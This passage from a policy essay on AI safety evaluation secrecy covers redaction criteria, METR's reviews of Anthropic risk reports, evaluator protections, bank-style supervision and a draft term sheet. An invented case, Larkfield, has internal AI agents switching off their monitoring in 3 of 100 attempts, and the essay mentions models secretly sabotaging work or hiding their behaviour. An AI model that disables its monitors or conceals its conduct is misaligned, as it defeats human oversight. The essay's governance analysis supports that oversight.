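Evaluators also complain that the information developers want to keep secret is often the evidence evaluators need. To judge how fast a developer's models will improve, an evaluator needs to know what is driving the improvement, which competitors also want to know. A rule that allows developers to redact commercially sensitive information can therefore remove the evidence for a finding without anyone acting in bad faith. Amodei's September proposal, as Charnock and colleagues summarise it, would let developers redact information that is commercially sensitive, security-sensitive, legally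 privileged or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If the October contract defines commercial sensitivity broadly, its "narrow" categories could be quite wide.

An evaluator with private access can still help outsiders by comparing what a company wrote for itself with what it published. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible but sounded much more certain than the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in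 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How to judge a redaction

METR set out four criteria in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which it completed in March. The Anthropic report assesses whether a model might secretly undermine the company's work. METR had read it in full and asked of the redactions in the public version:

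1. Scope: what kind of material did the developer remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does METR agree with the reasons that the developer gave publicly?
3. Balance: do the redactions weigh the developer's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: do any of them bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had removed five passages, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

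Anthropic also saw METR's review before publication, because the two had a mutual non-disclosure agreement. METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model, and stated that none of its major conclusions rested on the missing information. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. Readers in March thus had METR's assurance that the redactions were harmless, but METR had needed Anthropic's permission to publish it. The assurance is easier to believe because METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning at length and Anthropic still allowed publication.

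Anthropic's redactions in November were far more serious in scope and materiality than the five in March. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish's roadmap argument offers a justification for the redactions, though he accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check and called this a trade-off.

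To tell whether a redaction affects a conclusion, a reader should start with the evaluator's own statement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November statement warns of the opposite. Either kind of statement covers a whole report, so the reader then has to check what published evidence remains for each conclusion.

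METR's main November finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, holds up fairly well. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a comparison that METR was able to publish, in which Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. That supports a doubling, but METR could not give more detailed estimates because of the redactions, and its staff did not fully agree.

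METR's forecast that development could, by default, accelerate further is harder to check. It depends on whether anything will slow development down, and the commentator thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers who trust METR may accept the forecast, but they cannot test it without that analysis.

A redaction can protect a secret without removing the evidence for a finding. Suppose an evaluator reports that a developer's monitoring is too weak for its most capable agents, which switched it off in 3 of 100 attempts. If the developer redacts how the agents did this, readers can still decide whether the success rate is alarming. Without the rate, they have only the evaluator's opinion. An attacker gains much more from the method than from the rate, so a contract could keep the method confidential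 and guarantee that the rate is published.

This was harder in November, because the causes of the speed-up were both the finding and the information to be kept secret. Publishing them might well have helped other developers. Showing them to a government office with a duty of secrecy would have carried much less of that risk, so McCandlish's argument is weaker against that kind of disclosure. METR's right to dispute a redaction in public does not solve the problem, because the redaction stays in place and readers cannot see the disputed text.

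### Three proposals for better terms

Charnock and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues, and the AI Evaluator Forum have each proposed conditions for this work. The Forum's minimum conditions, as Charnock and colleagues cite them, mainly concern independence. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer or payments that depend on the result. The other two proposals go further into how information moves:

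| | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Handling secrets | Company devices, activity logs, limits on copies leaving the site, and rules for storing and deleting notes | Show the most sensitive material to part of the team, on site, or share AI-generated summaries of it |
| Public report | Detailed and at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | A summarised or redacted version |
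| Unredacted findings | To the developer, and in serious cases a largely unredacted report to a government body | To boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators |
| Protection from lawsuits | A promise by the developer in the contract | Safe harbours from policymakers and developers, conditional on following best practice |
| Changing jobs | A cooling-off period before joining the assessed developer or its competitors | Cooling-off periods in both directions |

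The two take similar positions on secrets. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a developer can damage an evaluator's independence by controlling the evaluator's notes too tightly. The AI-generated summaries that Brundage and colleagues suggest would suit information about computing budgets better than evidence about a model's honesty. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding its behaviour should not rely on a summary written by that model.

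Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator notify the developer of subpoenas and other legal demands, unless the law forbids it, and seek a protective order or confidential treatment where available. But a developer that volunteers for scrutiny still creates documents that a plaintiff can demand, which it could avoid by refusing evaluators. Charnock and colleagues worry that this will discourage the more responsible companies. Notice and protective orders solve only a small part of this problem.

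A safe harbour protects evaluators from being sued over their work. Charnock and colleagues favour a version in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The developer is the most likely plaintiff, but its promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems a test reaches by accident, which this year's incidents suggest is a real possibility. Only legislation could protect evaluators from legal action by these parties, and Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to provide that protection without leaving victims uncompensated.

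The proposals differ most on what the government should see. Charnock and colleagues propose that an evaluator take a serious concern first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and to a government agency only in exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety. The contract would name the agency and the threshold beforehand. Brundage and colleagues would have some regulators receive full reports even when there is no crisis.

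Routine filing has an advantage over the ladder. An evaluator that reports only emergencies has to accuse its host each time, and if it fears losing access, it will wait too long. If every full report went to the regulator, the regulator would learn of the 3 successes without anyone having to raise an alarm. But the state would hold a much more sensitive document than today's summaries, and the existing exemptions might not protect it. Developers will also resist, and Charnock and colleagues concede that even their route for exceptional cases may be hard to establish while assessments remain voluntary.

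Individual evaluators may need to speak when their own organisation won't. Charnock and colleagues want them to be able to report reasonable concerns about serious risks or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their employer. They propose that the contract include exceptions to confidentiality for this purpose. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter that evaluators issued in September, which also calls for protection from retaliation.

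A developer that has agreed to such an exception would struggle to sue an evaluator for writing to California's emergency office. Retaliation against the organisation is harder to prevent, since a developer can let the contract expire without giving a reason. A fixed-term contract that required a public explanation for ending it early would at least make such retaliation visible.

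## A draft regime for AI safety evaluations, tested on one case

The ORSA rules mostly control copies of a document, and copies of an AI assessment can reach the wrong people in the same ways as copies of an insurer's report. The clauses on ownership, written promises, notice and non-waiver therefore need little change for AI assessments. The annual cycle, the insurer's veto over consultants and the near-total secrecy towards the public are poorly suited to them.

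An annual report would be out of date for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) describes a similar problem at banks that use AI. A supervisor could once read a bank's credit scorecard, a short, fixed list of factors, but AI models change continuously and behave probabilistically.

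A veto over consultants would do more damage in AI because there are few to choose from, and many have worked for a rival. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe these agents as often unreliable.

Secrecy is more necessary here than in insurance, because a leaked description of how to switch off a safeguard could help an attacker anywhere, while a leaked capital forecast helps competitors and plaintiffs. It is also harder to justify. An insurer's failure mainly hurts its policyholders, but a dangerous model can hurt people who have never dealt with its developer and so cannot protect themselves by negotiating a contract or choosing another supplier.

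The frontier AI industry is also small. Insurers file about 300 ORSA reports a year, but only a few companies train models large enough for the state AI laws to cover, so a regulator can't easily hide one developer's figures among the others'.

### The case for supervising AI developers like banks

*Supervising Risk: A New Deal for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown, is among the papers that Charnock and colleagues list as arguing that AI oversight could borrow from industries with on-site reviews. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes two unnamed Wharton professors in what is probably a shorter version of the same proposal. The professors argue that banks are too complicated to govern by statute alone, too important to leave to market pressure, and too quick to change for a single approval to be enough. They think the most advanced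 AI developers need the same kind of supervision as banks. Bank examiners often work inside the institutions they oversee and see information that a bank could never safely publish. Industry fees could pay for an AI supervisor. The president could remove its leaders, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily political pressure.

The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* adds that the staff should follow particular companies long enough to understand them but need not sit in the office.

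Some evidence suggests that this works for banks. In *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cites research that closely supervised banks are safer and just as profitable, though he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) summarises research finding that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail, and that examiners add insight beyond the public data. It also reports that earlier intervention has the drawback of tightening credit.

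Critics point to 2023, when regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic, the third, fourth and second largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets (Tarullo 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*). *Experts Everywhere* blames examiners for missing a basic mismatch between short-term borrowing and long-term lending. But at Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had criticised the relevant weaknesses and then failed to make the bank fix them quickly. An AI supervisor could make the same mistake even with full access to confidential documents.

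The blog also argues that federal agencies leak and cannot keep out Chinese spies. The break-in at the OCC makes this hard to dismiss, but the argument mainly counts against giving the agency copies of documents. If examiners read them at the developer's offices instead, a spy would find little more to steal from the government.

Another difficulty is that bank supervisors, as Conti-Brown describes them, represent a government that has essentially guaranteed the resilience of the financial system, which gives it a direct stake in how banks manage risk. AI developers have no comparable guarantee. The public would still bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, however, and that seems a sufficient reason for a government to examine what happens inside these companies. Werbach and Conti-Brown don't propose copying all of bank supervision either, since Werbach, in *The Road to Accountable AI*,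 lists their earlier series as covering "lessons (and anti-lessons)" from it.

Cary Coglianese objects in *Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI tools, uses and harms vary widely. This is an argument against a single supervisor for all of AI, but a much weaker argument against a single supervisor for a few developers that use similar agents internally.

Accountability is a more serious concern. Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that supervisors have real power and sometimes limited oversight, though he thinks they often use that power effectively. According to a book review on Notice & Comment, a Yale regulation blog, bank supervision almost always happens "behind a veil of secrecy".

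The main rival proposal is an industry body under government oversight. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested such a body in July 2026. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokers fund and the SEC supervises. An article in Lawfare supports this kind of body because finance and AI both have rapid innovation, systemic risk, and firms that know more than their regulators. Another Lawfare passage concedes that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate dangerous models.

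An industry body could probably hire experts faster than a government supervisor, and public-records laws generally would not apply to its files. But it would hold information about every developer's weaknesses while being funded by those developers. The self-assessments would be safer with a government supervisor, provided it keeps few copies and cannot stay silent indefinitely.

### An illustrative term sheet

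The draft below is an illustration, not a model law. It assumes that Congress requires each large developer to file a full internal-use assessment every quarter and before major changes, and names a federal regulator to receive it. The draft needs federal legislation because a contract cannot bind courts, and a state privilege does not bind a federal judge hearing a federal claim. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), the June 2026 executive order created only a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators.

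| Term | Draft | Reason | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected documents | Protect the assessment, follow-up answers and official analysis when the regulator, its consultants or other authorised recipients hold them. Leave the developer's own copy and ordinary records open to discovery | Injured people need evidence, and a developer should not be able to hide records by filing them | Protect every copy, as the patient-safety law does, to encourage franker writing |
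| Permitted uses | Let the regulator order repairs or a halt and punish false statements, but not fine a developer for a weakness it reported and repaired on time | Only the regulator can force a repair | Allow fines too, which would punish carelessness |
| Control | Give the regulator ownership of its copies and the consultant's workings. Keep attack instructions at the developer's offices, where officials and consultants can read them | A thief could use the instructions against the developer or others | Give the regulator everything, so that it does not depend on the developer to preserve evidence |
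| Consultant conflicts | Require a three-year client list and bar individual reviewers from working for rivals for 12 months. Give the developer five working days to object, but no veto | Barring whole organisations could leave nobody to hire | Employ permanent government experts with no other clients |
| Retention | Consultant: 30 days after the regulator accepts its work. Regulator: one year for assessments and notes, seven for conclusions. Developer: five years for originals, including attack instructions | Recent filings allow comparison, and conclusions allow later review | Keep everything while the model is in use, because an old weakness may return |
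| Onward transfer | Require a written promise, a check of the recipient's law, and consent before any further transfer. Allow a short warning first in an emergency | One recipient with a weak law can expose the document | Leave transfers to the regulator's discretion, as New York does, which is faster |
| Non-waiver | Provide that filing and authorised sharing waive no existing privilege in any US court | Developers should not lose legal protection by answering fully | Exclude legal advice from filings, as Anthropic did with METR |
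| Notice | Make every holder tell the developer of a demand within two working days, unless the law forbids it | The developer may have only 14 days to object | Let the regulator handle all demands, which avoids delay by the developer |
| Minimum public statement | Make the developer publish the safeguard's name, the numbers of tests and failures, known harm and the state of repair. This is due 14 days after confirmed repair or 90 days after filing, whichever is earlier. The regulator may delay it twice, by 30 days each time | Outsiders who bear the risk learn of it without learning how to exploit it | Publish anonymised industry totals, which embarrass no single developer |

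Developers would probably object most to the exclusion of their own copies from the privilege, because protecting those copies would make frank writing less risky. The draft instead encourages candour by requiring an assessment, letting examiners compare it with the underlying test results, and waiving fines when developers fix problems promptly. Some developers will still write cautiously.

### Why anonymised totals protect little

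Suppose five developers report three incidents in a year, and the regulator publishes only that total. One developer knows that two of the incidents were its own:

3 − 2 = 1

The developer now knows that its four rivals had exactly one incident between them. An outsider would have to consider 35 ways to divide three identical incidents among five developers, but this developer has only four. If it also knows that three of its rivals weren't running the kind of agent involved, it knows the fourth had the incident.

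In a larger industry, a firm learns much less by subtracting its own incidents from the total. If 300 firms reported 60 incidents and one firm had two of them, that firm would learn only that the other 299 had 58.

The regulator could publish a range, such as "fewer than five", but that would tell the public very little. Breaking the total down by type would be more informative, but with five developers it would also make it easier for the best-informed rivals to identify the developer responsible. The draft instead names the developer and withholds the attack instructions, so that the public learns at least as much as the rivals do.

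### One assessment, from filing to deletion

Larkfield, an invented developer, finds that its internal AI agents switched off their monitoring in 3 of 100 attempts. It files its assessment on 1 March 2028. The regulator wants help from Whetstone, an invented consultancy. In the comparison case, Larkfield shares the assessment voluntarily, and only confidentiality contracts bind the regulator and Whetstone.

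| Date in 2028 | Event | With the term sheet | With only a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Larkfield files | It must report the failures. The regulator orders it to remove the agents' access to the monitoring settings | It can leave the test out, and the contract gives the regulator no power to order a repair |
| 3 March | The regulator proposes Whetstone | Larkfield objects to one of the four reviewers, who advised a rival until January. The regulator replaces that person, and work starts on 13 March | Larkfield can refuse consent or spend months negotiating |
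| 27 March | A safety institute in Estmere, an invented country where Larkfield has an office, asks for a copy | The regulator checks Estmere's law, gets a written promise, and sends the assessment on 7 April without attack instructions | The regulator needs Larkfield's consent, unless the contract already allows the transfer |
| 10 April | A journalist requests the assessment | The regulator refuses, but the journalist can read the public statement on 16 May | FOIA's business exemption probably covers Larkfield's text, but the regulator needs another ground to withhold its own analysis |
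| 12 April | A hospital suing Larkfield over a cyberattack subpoenas Whetstone | Whetstone notifies Larkfield by 14 April and refuses. On 19 May the judge upholds the refusal but orders Larkfield to produce its own copy | The judge can order both Whetstone and Larkfield to produce their copies |
| 2 May | The regulator confirms the repair and accepts Whetstone's work | The deadlines for publication and deletion start | No public statement is due, and any deletion date comes from the contract |
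| 1 June | Whetstone deletes the assessment and its notes | An officer certifies this, and the last backup expires on 30 August | Whetstone deletes its files if the contract requires it, but the hospital's lawyers may still have copies |

Whetstone's help is valuable in checking the repair. Larkfield changes the monitor on 20 April, and the agents then fail to switch it off in 100 new attempts. If the repair had done nothing and each attempt still had a 3% chance of success, 100 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time, so Whetstone asks for 200 more attempts. These also fail. With an unchanged 3% rate, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be about 1 in 9,000.

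Three successes in 100 attempts is a rough measurement, though, because the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from under 1% to over 8%. If it was near the bottom of that range, even 300 attempts without a success could be luck. The public statement therefore has to give the number of attempts as well as the number that succeeded.

The Estmere institute may already know about the problem, because developers sometimes report to foreign authorities themselves. OpenAI, for example, told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The regulator's rules do not cover a copy that Larkfield sends Estmere directly, so Larkfield should ask the institute for its own written promise.

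The hospital can get the assessment with or without the term sheet. The judge may let only the hospital's lawyers and experts see the attack instructions, but the hospital can still use the 3 successes to argue that Larkfield knew its monitoring was weak. The draft prevents Larkfield's filing from becoming a second source of evidence, but Larkfield can still be sued over the weakness.

Whetstone suspends deletion on 12 April because of the subpoena. It can meet the 1 June date only because the hospital agrees on 26 May that Larkfield's copy is enough. If the hospital had appealed, Whetstone would have had to keep the files longer under either arrangement.

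### If the regulator conceals the danger

Suppose Larkfield has not repaired the monitor by 30 May, 90 days after filing. The regulator told Congress in April that Larkfield's agents were under control, and would rather not correct that statement. The regulator could generally keep the assessment secret under ORSA's wording for as long as Larkfield withheld consent to publication.

Under the draft, Larkfield must publish its statement without waiting for the regulator. The regulator can postpone the statement only until 29 July, so the silence lasts at most 150 days. The regulator should have to explain each delay in writing to its inspector general (its internal watchdog) and to the congressional committees that oversee it. If the weakness remains, the statement should also say what Larkfield plans to do. Charnock and colleagues similarly want developers to publish which of an evaluator's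 recommendations they will adopt.

Some delay in disclosure is defensible. On 7 April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair privately briefed the chief executives of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic had declined to release the model publicly because it could find hidden software flaws faster than people or any existing tool. Publishing the flaws before anyone had fixed them would have helped attackers. But smaller banks may run the same software, so a regulator that warns only a few firms should record whom it told, why, and when it will warn the rest.

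Under the rules in the table, the regulator could still conceal a weakness that Whetstone found and Larkfield never reported. The publication deadline should also run from the day a consultant reports a failed safeguard. Whetstone's staff should be free to report to the inspector general without permission from the regulator, Larkfield or their employer. If the inspector general doesn't disclose the weakness either, the staff need a protected way to tell Congress.

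### If the developer calls everything confidential

Larkfield's assessment runs to 80 pages, each stamped "confidential". The stamp has almost no effect, because a document's protection depends on the law and the contents of the public statement are fixed. Larkfield also cannot protect its emails by attaching them to the assessment, since the originals remain open to discovery.

A cleverer developer would exploit the rule on attack instructions. If Larkfield classified 70 of the 80 pages as attack instructions, the regulator could read those pages only at Larkfield's offices and would have only the other 10 in its own files. Officials could not easily compare one quarter's assessment with the next, and Larkfield would know which pages they reread.

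The draft should therefore define attack instructions narrowly, as details that would materially help someone repeat the failure. Larkfield would have to give a reason for each passage it withheld, and the regulator would have ten working days to reject the label. If an examiner read all 70 pages on site and found that only nine qualified, Larkfield would have to hand over the other 61 or ask a judge to read them privately. The examiner could keep reading those 61 pages on site in the meantime.

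The regulator could fine Larkfield for labels that no reasonable person would defend, but a heavy fine might push a cautious developer into handing over dangerous details. More frequent inspections for developers that repeatedly overuse the label would be better. Either way, the regulator needs an examiner who can tell a harmless description from a usable attack. If it has to rely on a consultant who hopes to work for Larkfield, the consultant will decide most of the close cases in Larkfield's favour.
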